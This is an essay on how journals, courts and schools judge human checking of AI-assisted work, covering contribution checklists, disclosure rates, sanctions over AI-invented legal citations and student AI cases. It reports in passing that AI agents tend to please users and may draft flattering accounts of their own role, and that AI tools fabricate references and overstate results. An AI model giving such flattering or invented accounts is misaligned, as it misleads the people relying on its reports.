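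| Experimental design and implementation | Designing, coding and running the experiments | D | Checked that the AI had not strayed from the objectives |
| Data analysis and interpretation | Organising the data and interpreting the results | D | Reviewed and verified the analysis |
| Writing | Text, figures, layout and narrative | D | Fixed formatting and did tasks the AI had repeatedly failed at |

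The conference also published a total out of 12 for each paper (Agents4Science, *Paper Submissions*, 2025). If an A counts as 0 and a D as 3, *LECTOR* would score 11.

The explanations are more informative than the grades. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an accepted paper as 95% autonomous, although people selected the ideas, steered the AI and toned down its overoptimistic claims. That may be a fair estimate of the AI's share of the labour, but whoever chose the idea may have shaped the paper more than the system that wrote all the code. The scale doesn't specify whether to count hours, words or decisions. In *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), a person acted as a "mentor" who approved or rejected the AI's ideas. The grade would be the same whether the mentor considered those ideas carefully or rubber-stamped them.

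### Did the grades go with acceptance?

The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, human experts assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. The organisers' report, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), found that the most common pattern was a D at every stage. This pattern made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which the organisers took as a sign that better work tended to involve people more.

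The evidence for this is weak. The 14.9% is about seven papers, and there would have been about eleven if all-D papers had been accepted at the same rate as the rest. A difference of four papers could easily be due to chance. The difference almost disappears under a slightly looser definition, since papers with a C or D at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. Authors also assigned the grades themselves, and nobody seems to have checked them against records of the work.

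The organisers used an automated system to search the web for every reference, and it found nothing suspicious in only about 44% of submissions. A flagged reference isn't necessarily invented, because a search can miss a real paper, but authors also reported invented references, faulty code and exaggerated results. The AI reviewers made mistakes too. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while a human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or its results cherry-picked. These were 2025 models, so the error rates are out of date. Even so, a striking number of papers with human co-authors had references that a web search could not find, although looking up references is one of the easiest checks a person can do.

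The conference appears not to have been repeated. In August 2026, its website still showed only the 2025 edition. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* considered this kind of disclosure far more useful than banning AI from research.

### Boxes, roles and percentages

Grading the AI's share distinguishes a researcher who had AI correct punctuation from one who had it run the experiments, which a yes-or-no question would not do. Grades also show where in the project the AI did most. Bianchi and colleagues found from the grades that people contributed more to hypotheses and design than to analysis and writing.

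Many journals already use a list of roles for human authors. The CRediT taxonomy has 14, including conceptualization, formal analysis and writing the original draft, and a paper states which author filled each one. A role list works well for assigning credit among people, but an entry such as "formal analysis: Claude" does not show whether anyone checked the analysis. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, extend the idea to AI agents. Their checklist comes much closer to recording human direction than a percentage does, because it reports an agent's contribution by CRediT role and also who made each decision, where people agreed or disagreed with the agent, and how they verified its output.

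Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, a consultation document for research journals, also avoid percentages, arguing that there is no clear way to calculate how much of a piece of research AI influenced. They propose a list of 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing, and would require disclosure when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement". Authors would not normally have to mention spellchecking or polishing. This is the right criterion, but authors have to apply it to themselves, and someone who accepted an AI's analysis without much thought may not realise that it replaced their judgement.

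### Declared use and estimated use

All these forms depend on authors to fill them in honestly. The largest study of whether they do, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), covers 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu estimated how much of the abstracts was AI writing by finding the mix of typical human and AI text that best matched how often each adjective appeared. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

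They then searched the methods and acknowledgments of 75,172 full-text papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated rate of AI use was still about 40 times as high. Some of that gap may not be rule-breaking. The method for estimating AI use cannot distinguish drafting from polishing, which some publishers do not require authors to declare, and the search would have missed disclosures in cover letters.

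The 0.1% is probably also too low for journals in general, because most of the papers He and Bu could download were open-access. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals, and weighted the sample to match the literature. The share that disclosed AI writing help was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Actual use was almost certainly much higher, because words that language models overuse, such as "underscore" and "intricate", had become about twice as common in the articles' main text.

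Medical journals that ask every author about AI have not had much more success in getting them to disclose its use. The BMJ Group made its question about AI mandatory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues' *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* covers 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals between April and November that year. Authors disclosed AI use for only 5.7% of them, although 50% to 76% of researchers in recent surveys said they used AI in their research. The comparison is loose, because a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular paper.

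A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a report on He and Bu's study, raised a different objection, that the detection might be wrong and the suspected authors might not have used AI at all. Evanko and Di Natale answer this well for cancer research in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. They ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals. It flagged 23% of those from 2024, but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, when there should have been almost nothing to find. At the earlier error rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. According to Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025), which quotes a report in *Nature*, the publisher required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter did.

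### Stigma, vague rules and no checks

He and Bu suggest, without testing it, that authors may fear looking less original or getting a harsher review. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers are harsher on papers that disclose AI use. They took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI systems review the versions. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

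So authors who only used AI to polish their English would have had little to fear from these reviewers, while those who had delegated most of the work had a reason to understate the AI's share. The same reaction could have hurt the all-D papers at Agents4Science, if its AI reviewers read the checklists. It is unclear whether human reviewers react this way, since Leysen and colleagues know of no study that varied only the disclosure statement. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that a bare admission of AI use may count against a paper because readers learn that the authors used AI before they can see how anyone checked the output.

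Stigma can't be the whole explanation, because disclosure also depends heavily on how publishers ask. In Cokyasar's sample, 7.0% of articles from the publisher Elsevier disclosed AI use in 2025, compared with 1.3% elsewhere. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript, and differences in stigma seem unlikely to account for a fivefold gap. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosures in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, which encouraged a separate section on AI use. The figure was 40% at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing that let authors use a checklist instead.

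ICLR made the section mandatory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of the statements and found none in which the authors denied using AI. They classified 61 as help with writing, 37 as help with code, 37 as help with the research and 24 as work an agent did largely on its own. Computer scientists may be unusually comfortable admitting AI use, but the result suggests that many authors will describe it if they have to write something. The BMJ Group's 5.7% shows that a compulsory question is not always enough.

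Vague rules allow both honest and self-serving mistakes. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none of the policies of four major computing societies specified which details a disclosure should include. Many of the ICLR 2027 statements are also vague. An author who writes that AI "assisted" with experiments may mean that it suggested a setting or that it ran all of them. Leysen and colleagues graded ambiguous statements at the lowest level of AI use they could mean. Some authors hardly describe their own work at all. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated submissions to ICLR 2026. In it, authors denied that AI had any role in the ideas or experimental design and accepted full responsibility for the content.

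The lack of checking probably makes the other two problems worse. An author who worries about a harsh review, or is unsure what the rule covers, can say nothing and will almost certainly not be caught. Weaver and colleagues point out that silence can mean that the authors used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, hid it or never considered the question. They are consulting on whether to require authors who used no significant AI to say so. Authors could still lie, but they would have to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission.

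### When people report on their own part

How people misreport AI's role depends on what they stand to gain, so an assessor can't correct for it by assuming they understate it by a fixed amount. Authors submitting to an ordinary journal have reasons to make the AI's part look small, while those submitting to Agents4Science needed it to look large, because the conference did not accept mainly human work. Two researchers could honestly give the same project different grades, one a B and the other a C, and these incentives would push the grades further apart.

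Detectors can expose only some of this, because they estimate whether AI wrote the words. Amin and colleagues showed that a finished text cannot establish who contributed what, so the person's own account is often the main evidence of who supplied a paper's ideas and decisions.

Specific accounts are more useful than grades because someone can check them. Weaver and colleagues give the example of a statement that one author re-ran every analysis with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. A journal could ask that author for the scripts and output, but it could do little to check a D for data analysis or a claim that the authors "reviewed and edited all AI-generated content", another example from the paper.

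Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek would have the AI agent draft the checklist from the project's conversation history, then have the authors correct and approve it. This should save authors a lot of work and help recover details they have forgotten. But they warn that agents tend to please their users, and researchers have little reason to correct a draft that flatters them. Authors do not have to share the conversations, so readers may not be able to compare the checklist with them.

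## Court filings and the duty to check them

A journal seldom finds out that an author misdescribed how they made a paper, because few people have a reason to look. In court, the other side has every incentive to look up the cases a brief cites and show that they do not support the argument, and the judge may look them up again before relying on them. Courts apply a verification test. They care much more about whether a human checked the output against reality before relying on it than about how much of the brief the lawyer wrote.

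### Mata v. Avianca and the older duty

In American federal courts, the verification test comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates generative AI. A lawyer who signs a filing is certifying the whole document, regardless of who drafted it. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will.

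In 2023 the rule came up in a case involving ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used the chatbot for research in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The chatbot invented several court decisions, with quotations, and Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief that cited them without reading any of them. The airline's lawyers questioned whether the cases existed, and the court ordered copies, which could not be produced because the decisions were not real. According to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the truth came out only when the passenger's side faced sanctions.

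In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion, according to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023). He did not object to the use of AI, which he listed with junior lawyers, law students and research databases as an ordinary kind of help. But the lawyers had abandoned the "gatekeeping role" that existing rules gave them.

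Castel also gave heavy weight to the lawyers' conduct afterwards. He found bad faith in their "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, and said the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after the airline raised it.

### What counts as checking

Rule 11 does not define a reasonable inquiry, so later rulings have had to fill in who must check, against what, and how closely.

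In Johnson v. Dunn, decided in July 2025, a partner at the firm defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft motions without checking them, and some of the cases did not exist. The federal judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Two of them had not used ChatGPT. One had drafted the motions and trusted the partner's additions, and the other led the practice group and had his name on the motions. Lawyers can get help with checking citations, but after Johnson it is risky to assume that a colleague has done it.

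The English High Court took a similar position in its June 2025 ruling on Ayinde v. Haringey and a second case heard with it. In Ayinde, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone who has, must check the results against authoritative sources. They referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start any.

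Lawyers must check what a cited case says as well as whether it exists. In January 2026, in Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees, the other side complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' Delaware lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The cases were real, but Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, points out that the correction removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The lawyer's firm had an AI policy and over 200 trained staff, and he led its subcommittee on AI. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm was not sanctioned.

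Courts do not always penalize lawyers who fail to check their filings. In a 2025 New York case, Hall v. Academy Charter School, a lawyer filed a brief with three invented cases. A clerk had drafted it using Google, and no lawyer had checked the citations. The judge imposed no sanction because he found no bad faith and the lawyer had recently lost her husband. A week earlier, in Idehen v. Stoute-Phillip, another New York judge had fined a lawyer $1,000 and referred him to a disciplinary committee. That lawyer first said hackers had changed his filing, then admitted he had been in a hurry and had not reviewed the AI's cases. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these rulings, the judge considered that his shifting explanations turned a frivolous filing into egregious misconduct.

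Judges give a lot of weight to how a lawyer responds afterward, probably because they can see the response but usually cannot see whether anyone checked the brief before it was filed. Strictly, though, whether the lawyer tells the truth afterward is a separate question from whether anyone checked the brief.

### How many fake citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these incidents. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database includes dozens of countries, but it covers the United States especially well because American court records are easier to get. In Britain, a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

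Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of Charlotin's cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Fake citations therefore do not appear if nobody noticed them, or if the other side did but the judge never mentioned them.

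The number of cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers little more than half the quarter, but at that pace the quarter would still end at around 200. Recent figures may rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

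Some researchers had expected a worse outcome. In June, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, reported steady growth in such filings and predicted that the growth would not stop on its own. They had given the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were fake fell from about 25% with the early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model that is now a year old. Charlotin does not consider invented citations a major problem, given how many documents courts receive.

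### Certificates of human review

After Mata, many American judges wrote their own rules on AI. Some require the filer to certify that a human reviewed whatever the AI drafted.

A strict standing order in Colorado's federal court requires every filing to include a certificate stating whether generative AI was used, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. If AI drafted any of the language, even language that someone later edited, each signer must certify that the filer or another human personally reviewed it for accuracy and that all citations are to real authorities. A plaintiff who challenged this sort of order as compelled speech lost in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) considers that result plainly right, since courts already require lawyers to state facts such as a brief's word count.

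Other judges define the review differently. Yeary, who surveyed a number of these orders, describes a Texas judge who has the parties certify at the start of a case, before the documents are written, that a person will check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional databases. Judge Cronan in New York requires litigants to describe in detail the steps they took to verify what the AI generated. His rule gives the court something closer to process evidence, because a lawyer who did no checking would have to fabricate the description.

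Judge Broderick, also in New York, requires a certificate when a party drafts with AI but not when the party only uses it for research. This seems backwards for catching fake cases. ChatGPT invented the cases in Mata when Schwartz used it for research, and a lawyer who cites an invented case in a brief he wrote himself would not need a certificate.

### Disclosure and the San Diego form

Other courts ask parties to disclose that they used AI, and sometimes which tool. The federal bankruptcy court for the Southern District of California put General Order 210 into effect on 1 January 2026. The court announced the order twelve days after issuing a decision on whether to sanction a lawyer over a motion she had prepared with AI.

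The court's one-page form, *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), has the filer list the generative AI programs used in preparing the document and certify that they checked it for factual and legal accuracy using printed reports, traditional legal databases "or other reliable means outside of AI". Spell checkers, grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools and text polishers usually do not count. The filer does not have to identify which passages the AI wrote. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Oklahoma has asked for that since September 2023, under its general order on AI pleadings (2023).

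Checking anything "outside of AI" is getting harder. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that the major legal databases have used AI for decades to order search results. They now have generative tools too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, one of the best-known databases, without confirming them. A lawyer could do the same and believe, not unreasonably, that they had used a traditional legal database.

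Disclosure does not by itself make a filing accurate. In Perez v. Evans, a man representing himself stated seventeen times in one document that he was using ChatGPT, and the document still contained invented citations and quotations. His openness was one of the judge's reasons for not imposing a sanction. It presumably also prompted the court to look closely, which is probably the best argument for disclosure. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, an article in a journal for judges, objects that some orders are vague about which tools they cover, that others cover tools that do not invent anything, and that such orders can intrude on lawyers' confidential preparation of a case.

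### Florida's promise about the result

By the spring of 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own orders on AI, with different duties to disclose and certify. On 28 May, the state's Supreme Court replaced them all. It amended the rule on signatures so that from 15 June every signer, whether a lawyer or a person without one, represents four things by filing a document:

- They have read the document.
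- To the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", there are good grounds to support it.
- They are not filing it to cause delay.
- The legal authorities it identifies "exist and are accurately cited".

Only the last of these is new. The rule does not mention AI, although the court made clear in its opinion that invented authorities were the reason for it. If a filing is inconsistent with any of the four, judges can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard.

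In an accompanying order, *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), the chief justice called the local orders reasonable but said they had produced a patchwork. Florida's lower courts may no longer require anyone to disclose AI use or certify a filing's accuracy in some other way. They may still educate people about AI and warn them about sanctions. The court adopted the amendment without consulting anyone first and invited comments until 11 August (Ambrogi, 2026).

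A signer vouches for the grounds of the document only to the best of their knowledge, but the new clause does not apply that qualification to the authorities. Read literally, the clause means that a lawyer who spends an afternoon checking a citation and still gets it wrong has made a false representation. Under Rule 11, the same lawyer would probably be safe, because the inquiry was reasonable. Sanctions are optional under the Florida rule, so judges can take the lawyer's effort into account when deciding whether to impose one.

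The rule doesn't define "accurately cited". The phrase might mean only that the case name, volume and page are right, or it might also mean that the case supports the point. Under the broader reading, the lawyer in Leiske would have breached the rule even after his correction. Much of the rule's value depends on which reading the courts adopt, because an invented case is the easiest mistake for an opponent to catch.

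### New York, the Fifth Circuit and the complaint of redundancy

New York's policy, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026, two weeks before Florida's rule. It allows people to prepare court papers with AI and states that they should not have to disclose that they did so, because their duties are the same whatever tools they use. In a notice to lawyers, the court system says the rule requires them to "carefully review" AI-assisted papers and ensure that they contain nothing fabricated.

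New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) is weaker than the notice suggests, because the review requirement appears in a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. If a court adopts the rule, a signature certifies that the signer carried out the review and that the paper contains no fabricated material. Checking for fabricated material is much easier than checking whether the review took place. In New York courts that do not adopt the rule, lawyers have only their existing duties, which already forbid false statements and frivolous arguments.

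New York's advisory committee described its proposal in a memorandum as extending an existing obligation to AI, according to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, The More They Stay The Same*. Lawyers had already used the same argument to defeat a proposed rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In November 2023 the court proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy and approved it. Many of the lawyers who commented said this was unnecessary because they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. An Illinois magistrate judge also withdrew his AI order after almost a year, finding it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome (Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge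 Orders On Artificial Intelligence*).

The lawyers who called the Fifth Circuit's certificate redundant were right, at least formally. Rule 11 already forbids signing a brief without checking it, so a second promise to check adds no new obligation. The certificate could still serve as a reminder, which many of the people in Charlotin's database seem to have needed. The redundancy argument is less convincing against Florida's rule, because promising that every authority exists goes further than promising to have made a reasonable inquiry.

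Other states have proposed similar requirements. The State Bar of California's proposal would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The Texas proposal would have signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Because the Texas wording expressly covers quotations and holdings, it would settle part of what Florida leaves open.

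### Why results are easier to enforce than review

If a lawyer certifies that a person reviewed every sentence the AI drafted, a judge would need to know who in the lawyer's office opened each case and how closely they read it to prove this false. Much of that is confidential, and most of it leaves no record. But an opponent can usually show that a cited case does not exist by searching a database for a few minutes. In practice, judges learn that nobody reviewed a brief when someone finds a fake case in it, so they enforce certificates of review mostly based on what the brief contains.

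An invented case is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the brief properly, but accurate citations don't show that a lawyer checked them, because a better model may have produced them without any review. As models improve, fewer unreviewed briefs will contain invented cases that reveal the lack of review.

A rule about results also means that the court does not have to establish whether anyone used AI. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided State v. Smith, in which a lawyer's brief had cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that she had not checked them sufficiently, could not explain where they came from, and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her for possible discipline, without determining the citations'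 origin. It could do so because she had a duty to verify them whether or not she had used AI. Under a disclosure rule, the main question would have been their origin, which nobody could have established with confidence.

Litigants do not always help courts establish whether AI was used. In Ader v. Ader, a 2025 New York case, the defendants "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI, filed a second brief with even more invented citations, and eventually admitted using an AI tool. In another New York case that year, one side alleged that the other had drafted its papers with AI, but the judge could not confirm it.

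The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's rule falls between these positions. If a document turns out to be false or exaggerated because of the apparent use of generative AI, the panel strikes it and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected one. The mild penalty is sensible, but the panel still has to decide whether AI appears to have been used, and it is hard to see why an invented case should be treated differently when a human made it up.

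Florida's approach is harshest on people without lawyers, who use AI heavily and often cannot afford a commercial database. A free search can also miss real cases. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on real appeal briefs, some with planted errors, and found 132 correct citations that returned nothing when looked up in CourtListener, the largest free American source they used. A person who relied only on CourtListener could accuse an opponent of inventing a real case. Canada has a free public database that covers all its courts, so a tribunal there could fairly say that checking takes only "a simple search".

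Florida's rule also covers human error. The same AI systems found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs that lawyers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Florida judges will presumably not dismiss a case over a wrong page number, but the rule gives them no guidance on which errors justify dismissal.

It is much harder to check automatically whether a citation is accurate than whether the cited case exists. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error: non-existent cases, case names that did not match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed holdings. Nearly every system found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5, which found the most errors overall, caught only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because many page numbers are available only in paid databases. It caught 83% of the misdescribed holdings, but most of the passages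 it flagged were not planted errors. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task, 76% of the passages it flagged were planted errors, but it missed more than a third of the planted errors. Newer models probably do better, but checking the description of a holding still requires someone to decide what the court meant, and good lawyers can disagree about that.

### What a correct citation leaves out

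A lawyer can satisfy Florida's new clause without reading any of the cited cases, if an AI tool has checked the citations and happens to be right. That may be fine for the court, which needs reliable filings. The clause is less useful for determining whether a person exercised judgement, because it is about the finished document. The requirement that the signer has read the document is a small exception, but courts have almost no way to enforce it.

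The clause also covers only the authorities "identified" in a document, so it does not apply to an important case that the brief leaves out. Professional rules separately require American lawyers to tell the court about a binding precedent that goes directly against them, but not to find the best case in their client's favour. If an AI system misses that favourable case, the brief contains no citation for an opponent to check, and the opponent has no reason to mention the case.

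A brief can also cite its sources accurately and still reason poorly. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that a statute, a trial court's decision, a dissenting opinion and an agency's list of frequently asked questions support different kinds of claims. A brief could quote a dissent word for word and treat it as the law. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client did not need to give up. Hicks thinks only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch a harmful concession.

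In a hypothetical case, an AI system drafts a tenant's defence and concedes that the landlord's notice arrived on time, although the tenant has said all along that it did not. The draft cites ten real cases, all correctly. A busy lawyer reads it, finds it persuasive, runs the citations through a checker and signs. The lawyer has verified the law and may well believe that there are good grounds for the document, but nobody has considered whether to make the concession. Courts are good at catching fake cases because opponents have an incentive to look for them, but the landlord's lawyer benefits from this concession and will not challenge it.

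Certificates of human review are at least meant to address this problem. The Fifth Circuit's proposal covered legal analysis as well as citations, and a lawyer who took it seriously might have paused over the concession. But the court could not have told that lawyer apart from one who signed without thinking. Measuring how well a person checked something, rather than whether they promised to, is a problem for human oversight generally.

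### Does certification reduce false citations?

No published study appears to have measured whether certificates or disclosure rules reduce the number of fake citations. Both sides argue from incentives and from counts that cannot be used to determine whether these measures work.

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) claims that disclosure requirements are not working, because courts and opponents caught more than 1,500 invented citations across the United States in three years, over 650 of them in the first months of 2026. But AI use among lawyers grew enormously over the same period, and most federal judges had no such requirement for much of it, so the number might have been higher without the rules. The article argues more convincingly that a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations already risks a penalty under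 Rule 11, so having to sign one more statement is unlikely to change that lawyer's behavior.

The recent fall in Charlotin's numbers began before Florida's rule took effect, and Charlotin attributes it to better technology, so it does not show that any court's rule works. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require disclosure and verification from everyone. A researcher could compare their filings before and after the requirement began with those of similar districts that have no rule. The researcher would have to check a random sample of filings rather than count judges' findings, because a judge who has just written an order about fake citations will probably look harder for them. Florida could provide a second test, since its local disclosure rules ended the day the new warranty began.

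Some proposals would move the check to filing. The same *National Law Review* article suggests that lawyers upload a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's software can reject a filing if one is missing. Another *National Law Review* article would require a hyperlink from each citation to an authoritative source. Both measures would probably stop most invented cases before a judge saw them, without relying on anyone's promise. But they would not have stopped the Delaware lawyer's corrected brief, because the cases it cited were real and he could have attached them all.

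## Student work and the evidence that a student did it

A university sets an essay to find out whether a student can do something, such as weigh sources or build an argument. It has no use for the essay once someone has marked it, whereas a court needs the brief that a lawyer files. Universities therefore have good reason to apply an understanding test, which checks whether the person can explain or reproduce the work unaided.

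Written rules tend mainly to prohibit getting unauthorised help and presenting someone else's work as one's own. Levenson's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), a federal court ruling, quotes the 2023–24 handbook of Hingham High School in Massachusetts, which counts "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" as cheating and defines plagiarism as using "the language and thoughts of another author" without authorisation and representing them as one's own work.

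Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied a master's programme in public policy that requires applicants to attest that they had no prohibited help with writing or translation. The statement has covered generative AI since 2023. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the commercial detector GPTZero classified as probably mostly AI-written. Staff did not systematically look for violations, so the programme relied almost entirely on the signed statement to prevent them.

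The University of Sydney's *Sydney Assessment Framework* states that AI use in students' unsupervised work "cannot be banned, restricted, or controlled".

### The evidence in Harris v. Adams

Harris v. Adams involves a school rather than a university, but its record is unusually detailed. In late 2023, two Hingham students wrote a script for a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their history teacher, Susan Petrie, said she had allowed the class to use AI to brainstorm topics but not for the notes, script or final project. When the students submitted the script through Turnitin, which checks student work for copying and AI text, the service flagged parts of the script as AI-generated.

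Petrie then looked at the document's revision history, which showed that someone had pasted in large portions of the script. One student, identified in the ruling as RNH, had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. Neither finding was conclusive, because a student can draft elsewhere and paste in the result, and RNH had a partner who might have done more of the typing.

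The footnotes were harder to explain. The first cited a history of basketball that does not exist, and the third cited a nonexistent book by "Doe, Jane". A student could make up a source without AI, but would probably choose a more plausible author name. Two more software tools pointed to AI. Finally, RNH admitted that he had pasted in text from Grammarly, a writing assistant that can generate text, and described the prompt he had used.

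The school gave him a Saturday detention and zeros for two of the project's six components. His parents sued, asking the court to remove the detention from his record and raise his course grade from a C-plus to a B. On 20 November 2024 the magistrate judge refused to order either change while the case continued.

Levenson gave the most weight to the copied passages and the failure to cite the AI tool. Copying whole passages "powerfully supports" the conclusion that RNH knew he was breaking the rules, and if he had thought he was allowed to use AI text, he would presumably have cited the tool. The invented books suggested that the pair had not even looked at their sources. The AI detectors mattered least, because nobody disputed that RNH had used AI. The family's lawyer questioned their accuracy, but the judge did not have to decide that issue.

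The parents also argued that copying from AI is not plagiarism because AI is not an "author". Levenson answered that students may not pass off Beowulf or the Bible as their own, even though nobody knows exactly who wrote them.

The ruling gives an example of strong evidence but doesn't establish how much a school needs. The judge would have intervened only if the school's conduct "shocks the conscience", and RNH's admission made most of the other evidence unnecessary. If RNH had denied everything, the case would have depended on the revision history and the invented books.

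The school also let RNH start again, alone and on a new topic. Petrie would have given the original script 24 out of 30 for quality, and RNH's new final project got 65 out of 100. The tasks were different, so the marks are only loosely comparable, but the second was probably better evidence of what RNH could do.

### Why the finding against Orion Newby failed

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, denied using AI to write his essay. He is autistic, and a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with it. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and his history professor gave it a zero and reported him. According to Newsday, the essay was deemed "too advanced" for a first-year student, and the university said in court papers that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his experience of grading thousands of papers. Newby's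 parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both rated it human-written.

The university found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed him, apparently surprised that the system had treated him as responsible by default. The professor advised Newby to tell the integrity officer that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

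Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding against Newby on 28 January 2026 and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined his own accusation. The officer had ignored the parents' evidence, the university had denied Newby the adviser its code promised, and an appeal to the person who made the decision was not meaningful. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate or whether Newby had used AI.

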